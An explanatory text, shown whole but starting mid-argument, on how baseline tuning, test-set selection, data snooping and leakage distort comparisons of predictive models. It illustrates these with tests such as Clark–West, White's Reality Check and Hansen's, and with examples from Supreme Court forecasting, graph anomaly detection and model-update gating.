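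A learned predictor can also lose only because the baseline was tuned on the same data. In the earlier example with three windows, the tuned baseline scored 67.5%, while a forecaster with no way to choose among the windows would expect to score 65.3%. A learned predictor that scored 66.5% would lose to the tuned baseline but still be the better choice for that forecaster.

A signal can also have no effect on accuracy. If a fact about a case raises the chance of Affirm from 55% to 70%, the best guess is Affirm either way, so the fact can't improve accuracy. It would improve a forecast of the probability, and squared error would measure that improvement.

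### Clark and West's adjustment

*Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models* (Clark and West, 2006) shows how to use squared error to distinguish useless variables from useful ones whose signal is hidden by estimation error. Two models are nested if setting some of the larger model's coefficients to zero gives the smaller model. If the extra variables are useless, their true coefficients are zero, but the estimates won't be exactly zero. Those estimates add noise to the larger model's forecasts, so we should expect it to lose.

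The adjusted test has these steps:

1. For each period, compute the squared error of the smaller model's forecast.
2. Subtract the squared error of the larger model's forecast.
3. Add the squared gap between the two forecasts.
4. Average the results over all periods and divide by the standard error of that average.
5. Reject the null hypothesis at the one-sided 5% level if the ratio is above 1.645.

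Suppose the smaller model forecasts 2 and the larger one forecasts 5. The adjusted result is the smaller model's squared error minus the larger model's, plus the squared gap between the two forecasts. If the outcome is 3, the result is 1 − 4 + 9 = 6. If the outcome is 1, it is 1 − 16 + 9 = −6. When the extra variables are useless, the larger model's forecast is shifted towards the outcome about as often as away from it, and the adjusted results average zero. Without the adjustment they would average −9, the negative of the squared gap.

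Clark and West simulated forecasts of share returns with a useless extra variable. In one setting with 720 forecasts, the model with that variable had an average squared error 0.24 higher than the model without it, against a true error variance of 18. Their adjustment for this gap reduced the average difference to 0.01. Across 48 settings, a nominal 10% test typically rejected a true null hypothesis less than 1% of the time without the adjustment and 8% of the time with it. When the variable had a real effect, which lowered the squared error by about 5%, the unadjusted test detected it in 3% of simulations with 360 forecasts and the adjusted test in 19%.

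They also applied the test to real data, and in both of these comparisons the larger model lost:

| Forecast | Extra variable | Smaller model's squared error | Larger model's squared error | Adjusted t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US share returns, 492 months | Dividend-price ratio | 18.92 | 19.57 | 0.04 |
| US economic growth, 80 quarters | Index of economic activity | 3.89 | 3.93 | 2.07 |

For share returns, the larger model only ties the baseline after the adjustment, so there is no evidence that the dividend-price ratio helps. For economic growth, there is good evidence that the index contains information about the next quarter.

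The adjusted test checks whether the larger model has picked up a signal, but a forecaster usually wants to know whether that model forecasts better. Clark and West found a signal in the index, but the model that used it still had slightly larger errors than the model without it. In the example above, when the outcome was 3, the larger model's result was positive although its forecast was further from the truth, because the forecast had moved in the right direction and overshot. A significant result is a reason to collect more data or estimate the model more cautiously, but it doesn't mean that the larger model already forecasts better.

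The theory behind the test covers linear models fit by least squares. It doesn't apply directly to a comparison of accuracy between a random forest and a window baseline, so we can't use it to explain why a forest lost.

### A loss to the best of five models

Crosse, Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Selectors Cannot Beat the Best Single Model*, encountered this ambiguity when predicting which students would drop out of an online computer science course. They trained selectors to choose one of five predictive models for each student. In the main comparison, the selectors scored between 74.3% and 75.3%, while the best single model scored 76.2%.

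Crosse and colleagues chose that best model by its accuracy on the test data, and they call it a "hindsight reference" that nobody could deploy. Each test set had only 200 cases, so a one-point gap is a difference of two students. If two models are equally accurate but exactly one of them is right on 10% of 200 cases, picking the better scorer gains 0.9 points on average. This kind of luck could explain most of the gap.

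They then repeated the comparison with 2,000 test cases and up to 8,000 training cases. With the most training data, their best selector tied with the hindsight reference at 75.3%. It beat the model with the highest accuracy on the training data by 0.6 to 1.1 points, depending on the amount of training data. Their text gives the range as 0.6 to 0.9, but one row of their table shows 1.1.

The training-data reference may be too easy to beat. The hindsight reference beat it by 0.5 to 1.4 points, and luck alone probably doesn't explain that, because the selection gain in the two-model example falls to about 0.3 points with 2,000 test cases. Training accuracy is a poor way to choose a reference because it favours models that memorise. Crosse and colleagues already had cross-validated predictions for every training case, and the model with the best cross-validated accuracy would be a fairer reference.

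They also report that an ideal selector, which always picks a correct model if there is one, would score 82.5%. This doesn't show that a real selector could gain six points. If two models with 75% accuracy are each right on a random 5% of cases that the other gets wrong, an ideal selector scores 80%, even though nothing about the students predicts which model is right. Crosse and colleagues conclude that they can't reliably identify the right model from their data, and the tie with the hindsight reference is consistent with that.

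### Choosing the window from earlier terms only

For data in time order, the fairest baseline is one that a forecaster could have used at the time:

1. Before each term, score every window on all earlier terms.
2. Choose the window with the best score.
3. Use it to guess the outcome of every case in the new term.
4. Add the new results to the record and repeat for the next term.

The forest in the Court study already follows this principle. The first choices of window would be unreliable, since 1816 had only 25 earlier terms to score.

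This baseline can be harder to beat than the best fixed window. Suppose we score the windows in the two-century table on only the last 30 terms. We would start with M = 10 and switch to M = 4 about 18 terms into the second century. The baseline would then score about 67.6% overall, compared with 66% for the best fixed window, and the learned predictor's lead would shrink from 2 points to 0.4. If we scored the windows on the whole record, M = 10 would stay ahead to the end, because its early lead would take 150 terms to disappear.

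How far back to look is therefore also a setting, and we have to fix it before seeing the results. *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters* (Inoue, Jin and Rossi, 2014) studies the same problem in economics, where an inflation forecast might use the last ten or thirty years of data.

### Cross-fitting the baseline

For data without a time order, we can tune the baseline by cross-fitting:

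1. Divide the cases into five folds.
2. For each fold, find the setting that scores best on the other four.
3. Score that setting on the fold.
4. Combine the five folds, and compare the baseline case by case with a learned predictor that we trained and tuned on the same folds.

Cross-fitting can make a baseline too weak. Suppose 50 of 100 cases end in Affirm and 50 in Reverse, and the baseline guesses the more common outcome among the cases it is fitted on. If we leave out one Affirm case, 49 Affirm and 50 Reverse cases remain, so the baseline guesses Reverse and is wrong. Leaving out a Reverse case makes it guess Affirm, which is also wrong, so it scores 0% overall. Using a few large folds with the same mix of outcomes in each avoids this.

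Some image classifiers make many cropped copies of a picture and average their predictions over the most promising ones. The standard method keeps the copies on which the classifier is most confident. Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026), in *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, compared it with a new method that also considers how much of the picture each copy shows. They cross-fitted the new method's two settings, the weight on this information and the number of copies to keep, but left the standard method at its published setting. The new method was more accurate on 14 of 15 datasets, by about one point on average, and McNemar's test was significant on seven.

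They point out that part of this gain could come from choosing the number of copies. Setting the weight to zero gives the standard rule for ranking copies, but with a cross-fitted number of copies instead of the published one. Cross-fitting the number for the standard method as well would separate the effect of this choice from the effect of the weight.

The result of cross-fitting also depends on how the data are randomly divided into folds. Gauran, Ombao and Yu (2024) showed this in *Predictive Performance Test based on the Exhaustive Nested Cross-Validation for High-dimensional data*, using gene measurements from 64 rats given the painkiller acetaminophen. Across 500 random divisions, the test for two blood measurements was significant for some divisions and not for others, with both five and ten folds. They use nested cross-validation, in which an inner loop chooses the settings and an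 outer loop measures the error, and they average over every possible division. This would normally take far too much computing, so they derived a formula for ridge regression that avoids refitting the model. For other methods, we can average over many random divisions.

### Repeating the tuning in every resample

If we keep the tuned baseline, we can include the tuning in the cluster bootstrap described earlier:

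1. Record whether each window's guess was right on every case.
2. Draw a resample of whole terms.
3. Score every window on the drawn terms and choose the best.
4. Compute the learned predictor's lead over that window.
5. Repeat thousands of times.

The spread of these leads includes the uncertainty about which window is best, which we would miss if we treated M = 10 as fixed. We can also estimate the selection gain from the resamples. If the chosen windows average 67.9% in the resamples and the same windows average 67.4% on the real record, the estimated gain is 0.5 percentage points.

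In a label-permutation test, we have to tune the baseline again after every shuffle. Otherwise the baseline has its tuning advantage on the real data but not on the shuffled data, and the p-value for the learned predictor's lead is too large. Retuning makes no difference if we shuffle the Court's outcomes only within terms, since every window then keeps its score.

### Plotting the lead against every window

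The simplest alternative is to show the result for every window. For the Court study, this would be a graph of the forest's lead over the baseline at each window from 1 to 199 terms, with confidence intervals that allow for clustering by term. By the intersection-union argument, the smallest z on the graph gives the p-value for the whole family. We could add points for always guessing Reverse and for the baseline tuned on earlier terms.

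Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, developed tests across all windows for a related problem. The window is the amount of past data used to fit an economic model, and choosing it well helps the learned predictor but not the baseline. Studies of exchange rates had used windows from 93 to 216 months. In simulations with 200 periods, trying every window from 30 to 170 periods and keeping the most favourable result gave false positive rates of 18% to 25% for nominal 5% tests. Trying only five windows still gave more than 13%.

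A researcher who reports the largest statistic over such windows needs a higher threshold. For two non-nested models, Rossi and Inoue raise it from 1.96 to 2.75 in a two-sided 5% test. When the window is a setting of the baseline, we need the smallest statistic instead, and the ordinary threshold is enough.

Rossi and Inoue's graphs also show for which countries and window lengths a model works. With a single window of 120 months, a model based on interest rates forecast the Canadian and Italian exchange rates significantly better than a forecast of no change. Across all the windows, the evidence for such models was strongest with short ones, which they attribute to relationships that change over time.

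## What if the learned predictor was also chosen using the test data?

Choosing a learned predictor by its test scores inflates its lead over the baseline, just as tuning the baseline on the same data reduces it. If a researcher tries 20 predictors and reports the best one, the reported lead is the largest of 20. An ordinary significance test treats that lead as if it came from the only predictor tried, so it rejects a true null hypothesis too often.

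Suppose all 20 predictors are exactly as accurate as the baseline, and the researcher tests each one at the one-sided 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false win is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The best predictor's measured lead over the baseline is also inflated. With 1,000 cases, 10% of them discordant, each measured lead has a standard error of 1 percentage point, and the largest of 20 independent leads averages about 1.9 points.

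Leads are rarely independent, because the candidates are tested on the same cases and compared with the same baseline. If all the accuracies are equally noisy and uncorrelated with each other, the shared baseline alone gives the leads a correlation of 0.5. The leads of two versions of one random forest would be much more strongly correlated. The table assumes normally distributed leads with the same correlation between every pair.

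| Correlation between leads | Chance of at least one false win among 20 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 34% |
| 0.9 | 14% |
| 1 (identical candidates) | 5% |

A Bonferroni correction would test each of the 20 candidates at 0.25%. This keeps the overall false positive rate at or below 5% whatever the correlation, but it is too strict when the candidates are similar. At a correlation of 0.9, it rejects a true null hypothesis only about 1% of the time.

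### White's Reality Check

White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, describes the problem as practically unavoidable with time series, because there is usually only one history to study. White's test replaces the ordinary threshold with one that depends on how many candidates there are and how similar they are:

1. Compute each candidate's lead over the baseline in every period, and average it over all periods. The largest average lead is the observed maximum.
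2. Draw a block-bootstrap resample of the periods, as in the t-test section, using the same blocks for every candidate.
3. Compute each candidate's average lead in the resample and subtract its original average lead. This is called recentring.
4. Record the largest of the recentred leads.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 thousands of times. The p-value is the share of resamples whose maximum is at least as large as the observed one.

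Recentring treats every candidate as if it tied with the baseline. Using the same blocks for all candidates preserves the correlation between them, so adding a near copy of an existing candidate hardly changes the p-value.

For example, suppose three candidates have these leads over 200 periods, in percentage points.

| Candidate | Average lead | Standard error | Average lead in one resample | Recentred lead |
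|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.6 | +0.6 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | −0.8 |
| C | −4.0 | 2.0 | −3.1 | +0.9 |

The maximum in this resample is 0.9, below the observed maximum of 2.0, so the resample does not count towards the p-value. If the leads were independent and roughly normal, about 18% of resamples would have a maximum of 2.0 or more, giving a p-value of 0.18. Testing candidate A alone would give 0.006.

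Most of the difference comes from candidate C, which is clearly worse than the baseline. Recentring treats it as equal to the baseline, and its lead is so noisy that it then exceeds 2.0 in 16% of resamples. The Reality Check can therefore miss a good predictor if the researcher also tried some bad and erratic ones.

### Hansen's test of superior predictive ability

Peter Hansen proposed two changes in 2005 to fix this weakness. The first divides every lead by its standard error, so that noisy candidates no longer dominate the maximum. The second skips the recentring for any candidate that trails the baseline by more than √(2 ln ln n) standard errors, where n is the number of periods. For 200 periods, the cut-off is 1.83.

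Candidate C trails by 2 standard errors, so it keeps its negative average and is almost never the maximum. The observed maximum is now A's lead of 2.5 standard errors, and the p-value falls from 0.18 to about 0.012. That is twice the p-value for A alone, because only A and B could still realistically produce a large lead by luck.

Both tests need the leads of every candidate the researcher tried, including the abandoned ones. If the researcher tried 20 predictors but includes only the five that looked promising, the p-value will be too small. The standard versions also assume that the baseline is not a special case of every candidate, so they are not suitable for the nested models that Clark and West studied.

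### The candidates in the Court study

Katz and colleagues report that random forests did better "in our testing" than support vector machines and a simple neural network. They don't give the other methods' scores or say which terms they tested them on, so we can't run either test from the published results.

They also searched over the number and depth of the trees and other settings, repeating the search for each term. The gain in accuracy was too small to justify the extra computing and the less stable predictions, so they kept a simpler forest. They simulated both a forest rebuilt every term and one that grows, but published results only for the growing one. Because they passed over slightly more accurate settings, the published forest probably gained less from selection than their most accurate candidate would have.

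Earlier versions of the code, released in October 2015 with *Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States*, allow a partial check. They all cover the terms from 1951 to 2014, and they include random forests and extremely randomized trees, a similar method that chooses split points at random.

| Predictor | Votes right | Cases right | Paired t, cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Reverse | 57.0% | 64.4% | – |
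| Random forest, 10 trees added per term | 65.4% | 67.7% | 5.8 |
| Random forest, 100 trees added per term | 65.6% | 67.9% | 7.0 |
| Extremely randomized trees, 20 added per term | 65.5% | 67.6% | 5.0 |

The variants' accuracies differ by at most 0.3 points, so choosing among them could not have produced a lead of three points on cases or eight on votes. But the two-sided p-values for cases range from 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁹, a factor of about 2,000. This is partly because each case counts once in the scoring of the 100-tree version and once per vote in the scoring of the other two.

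The published p-value for cases, of order 10⁻⁵, would remain below 0.05 after a Bonferroni correction for 20 candidates, which raises it to about 0.0002. If neighbouring terms also had a correlation of 0.3, the t-statistic would fall from about 4 to 2.9 and the uncorrected p-value would rise to about 0.002. Correcting for about 30 candidates would then raise it above 0.05.

Katz and colleagues already used tree ensembles in their 2014 preprint, when the database went back only to 1946. The terms from 1816 to 1945 became available later, so results on them could not have influenced the original choice of tree ensembles, but they could have influenced later decisions, such as how many trees to add each term.

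### The October 2024 rerun

The best protection against selection is to test a predictor on cases decided after its design was fixed. Stiglitz's rerun of the Court study's forest, trained on about 80,000 votes, is such a test, with full results for the October 2024 term.

| Predictor | Votes right | Cases right |
|---|---|---|
| Forest, all features | 68% | 75% |
| Forest, only features known at argument | 68% | 73% |
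| Always Reverse | 65% | 73% |

If the forest and the rule disagreed on 14% of the 56 cases, as in the 2015 code, the standard error of the forest's two-point lead would be about 5 points. The 95% interval would run from about −8 to +12 points, which includes both zero and the 2.7-point lead in the original study. The rerun is free of selection but too small to confirm or refute the original result.

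Stiglitz did use the test term to adjust another competitor, an algorithm that Theodore Ruger and colleagues built to predict the 2002 term. Trained only on the two terms since the Court's last change of membership, it was right on 70% of cases. Stiglitz considered this poor and retrained it on all terms since 2010, which raised its accuracy to 72%. Choosing the training terms this way favours the competitor, so the comparison is slightly harder for Stiglitz's own model.

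Stiglitz's own language model used information that Stiglitz had prompted other language models to extract from the briefs and lower-court decisions. If any of those other models had been trained on texts written after the cases were decided, their output could have contained hints about the outcomes. Live forecasts avoid this risk, and Stiglitz has posted some publicly for the term that began in October 2025.

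### How the time of a decision can leak its outcome

Leakage occurs when a predictor receives information that would not be available when someone needed the forecast. The main possible source of leakage in the Court study is the delay between oral argument and decision, because its final length is known only on the day of the decision. Divided courts tend to take longer, and Katz and colleagues note that the ten fastest decisions in each of the last three terms were nearly all unanimous.

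Suppose the Court decides half its cases after 60 days and the other half after 150 days, and reverses 80% of the quick cases and 40% of the slow ones. On the day of argument, a forecaster cannot tell which cases will be quick. The overall reversal rate is 60%, so always guessing Reverse is right 60% of the time. A model given the final delay predicts Reverse for the quick cases and Affirm for the slow ones, and is right 70% of the time.

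A forecaster who keeps updating the delay, as Katz and colleagues propose, would also reach 70%, but only if we score the last forecast before each decision. For every slow case, the forecast would be Reverse for the first 60 days and then Affirm. The 70% figure would apply to an investor who can trade until the decision, and the 60% figure to someone who has to act on the day of argument.

The delay's real effect on the forest is uncertain. It was the most important of 1,365 features in the 2015 random forests, according to a measure of how much each feature helps the trees separate outcomes, but that measure tends to favour features with many possible values, such as a number of days. The version of *Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States* that used extremely randomized trees was almost as accurate, and the delay wasn't among its ten most important features. In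 Stiglitz's rerun, removing such late information reduced the number of correct predictions by only one.

### The best of 277,201 crowds

FantasySCOTUS is an online contest where anyone can predict Supreme Court justices' votes. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017), in *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions*, used its records to test 277,201 rules for combining participants' forecasts. The rules varied in how many past cases a participant needed to qualify, how many top-ranked participants to include and how much weight to give each one. They tested every rule on the same 425 cases, from the terms beginning in 2011 through 2016.

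| Rule | Cases right |
|---|---|
| Always Reverse | 64.6% |
| Simple majority of all participants | 66.4% |
| Most accurate participant so far | 65.7% |
| Most accurate participant with at least five past cases | 72.8% |
| Average of all 277,201 rules | 74.1% |
| Best rule | 80.8% |

The study's abstract gives 80.8% as the highest known accuracy for this task. The rule behind it uses the 22 most accurate participants with at least five past cases, and gives more weight to those ranked higher. Katz and colleagues chose this rule because it scored highest of all the rules on all 425 cases, and they call its accuracy a performance "ceiling". Each forecast in the simulation uses only earlier results, but nobody in 2011 could have known that 22 participants would work best. The ten-term window in the Court study has the same flaw, but there the tuning helps the baseline rather than the predictor.

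With 277,201 candidates and 425 cases, the selection-gain formula limits the gain from selection to 12 points. The best rule is only 6.7 points above the average rule, so the formula cannot rule out that the whole gap is luck. The actual gain from selection is probably much smaller because the rules draw on the same participants. A single score has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so the gap is 3.2 standard errors. It would take about 1,000 equally good and unrelated rules for the best to be that far above the average by luck, and probably many more if the rules were related. Some of the gap is therefore likely to be real. To estimate how much, we could choose the best rule before each term using only earlier cases, then score it on the new term.

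The evidence that crowds beat always guessing Reverse is much stronger, because it doesn't depend on picking a winner. All but eight of the rules did better on cases, and those eight relied on two participants who often tied. The 277,193 wins all come from the same 425 cases, so they are not independent confirmations. But if the cases were independent, a typical rule with a 9.5-point lead would have a McNemar z of at least 2.5, even if it and the baseline were never wrong on the same case.

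In the October 2024 term, FantasySCOTUS's pooled forecast, which Stiglitz's model beat, was 76% accurate, only about 3 points better than always guessing Reverse. That forecast may not use the best rule from the crowd study, and one term is a small sample, but the result suggests that 80.8% is not a safe estimate of future accuracy.

### Choosing the best epoch on the test set

Researchers can also select on the test data without comparing different methods. A neural network learns in repeated passes through the training data, called epochs, and its test score rises and falls between epochs. Reporting the best epoch's test score means choosing the best of several hundred versions of one predictor.

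Hossain, Fuad and colleagues (2026), in *The Selection Rule Decides the Winner*, measured how much this practice matters in graph anomaly detection, the search for unusual members of a network, such as fraudulent accounts. They trained three methods, including their own, OUTPOST, for 400 epochs with ten random seeds and identical data splits. They scored every run twice, once at the epoch with the best test score and once at the epoch with the best score on separate validation data. The score was AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random anomaly above a random normal case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

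On two of the seven networks that all three methods could handle, the choice of epoch decided which method came first:

| Network | Epoch chosen on | DEMO | NSReg | OUTPOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | Test data | 0.888 | 0.876 | 0.870 |
| Photo | Validation data | 0.774 | 0.793 | 0.791 |
| Computers | Test data | 0.778 | 0.837 | 0.851 |
| Computers | Validation data | 0.727 | 0.785 | 0.771 |

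Under the test rule, OUTPOST and NSReg each led on three networks. Under the validation rule, NSReg led on five and OUTPOST on two. Hossain and colleagues therefore reported a result that counts against their own method. They also registered 40 predictions before the relevant runs and reported that 12 were wrong.

Choosing OUTPOST's epoch on the test data raised its AUC by 0.045 to 0.080 on three networks where researchers had relabelled small ordinary classes as anomalies, but by only 0.002 to 0.014 on three networks with real fraud labels. On the relabelled networks, this gain was larger than 13 of the 14 differences between methods scored under the same rule.

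Much of this bonus probably comes from knowledge of the test data rather than luck. The relabelled networks contain kinds of anomaly that the training and validation data lack, so the validation score is a poor guide to which epoch finds them best. The real fraud networks have no unseen kinds. A user facing new kinds of anomaly would have the same problem, so choosing the epoch by validation score is still more realistic.

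Hossain and colleagues also found that, on all six networks they tested, a difference in AUC of 0.002 between two settings was smaller than its standard error, even with ten seeds. Choosing a setting because of a lead that small is therefore mostly a matter of chance.

### False improvements

The same problem affects people who maintain a predictor and must decide whether to replace it. In *BRIDGE*, Sunaryono (2026) studied the common rule of accepting any update that scores higher on validation data, when the update was already the best of several candidates on those data. Sunaryono judged the accepted updates on other data set aside from the start, and called an update a false improvement if it did no better there than the current model.

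The alternative is a gate with three requirements:

1. Divide the validation data into three folds, choose the update on two folds and judge it on the third, as in cross-fitting.
2. Resample the judged cases to find a lower bound for the gain, which the true gain should exceed about 95% of the time.
3. Accept the update only if the lower bound is above a minimum gain fixed in advance.

The table gives the share of accepted updates that were false improvements.

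| Collection | Any gain accepted | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| 11 new datasets | 19.1% | 1.1% |
| Synthetic tasks | 20.7% | 1.7% |
| 12 clinical tasks | 20.0% | 0% |
| 39 supporting datasets | 12.5% | 0.5% |
| 14 datasets from the OpenML collection | 25.6% | 1.0% |

Small gains were the least reliable. When the validation gain was half a point or less, 38% to 64% of accepted updates were false improvements, compared with 0% to 4% when it was above two points. We would expect roughly this from the sample size. Sunaryono used at most 1,800 cases to choose and judge an update. If two models differ in correctness on 10% of them, the standard error of the gain is about 0.75 points. A half-point gain on 28,000 cases would be much stronger evidence.

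The false-improvement rates depend on two choices in the design. Sunaryono counts a tie as a false improvement because replacing a model takes resources even if accuracy stays the same. An update with a tiny real gain can also look like a false improvement by chance, because the data set aside for judging are a finite sample. A strict gate will reject many such updates. That is reasonable if replacing the model is risky or takes a lot of resources, but less attractive when updates are easy and small gains add up.
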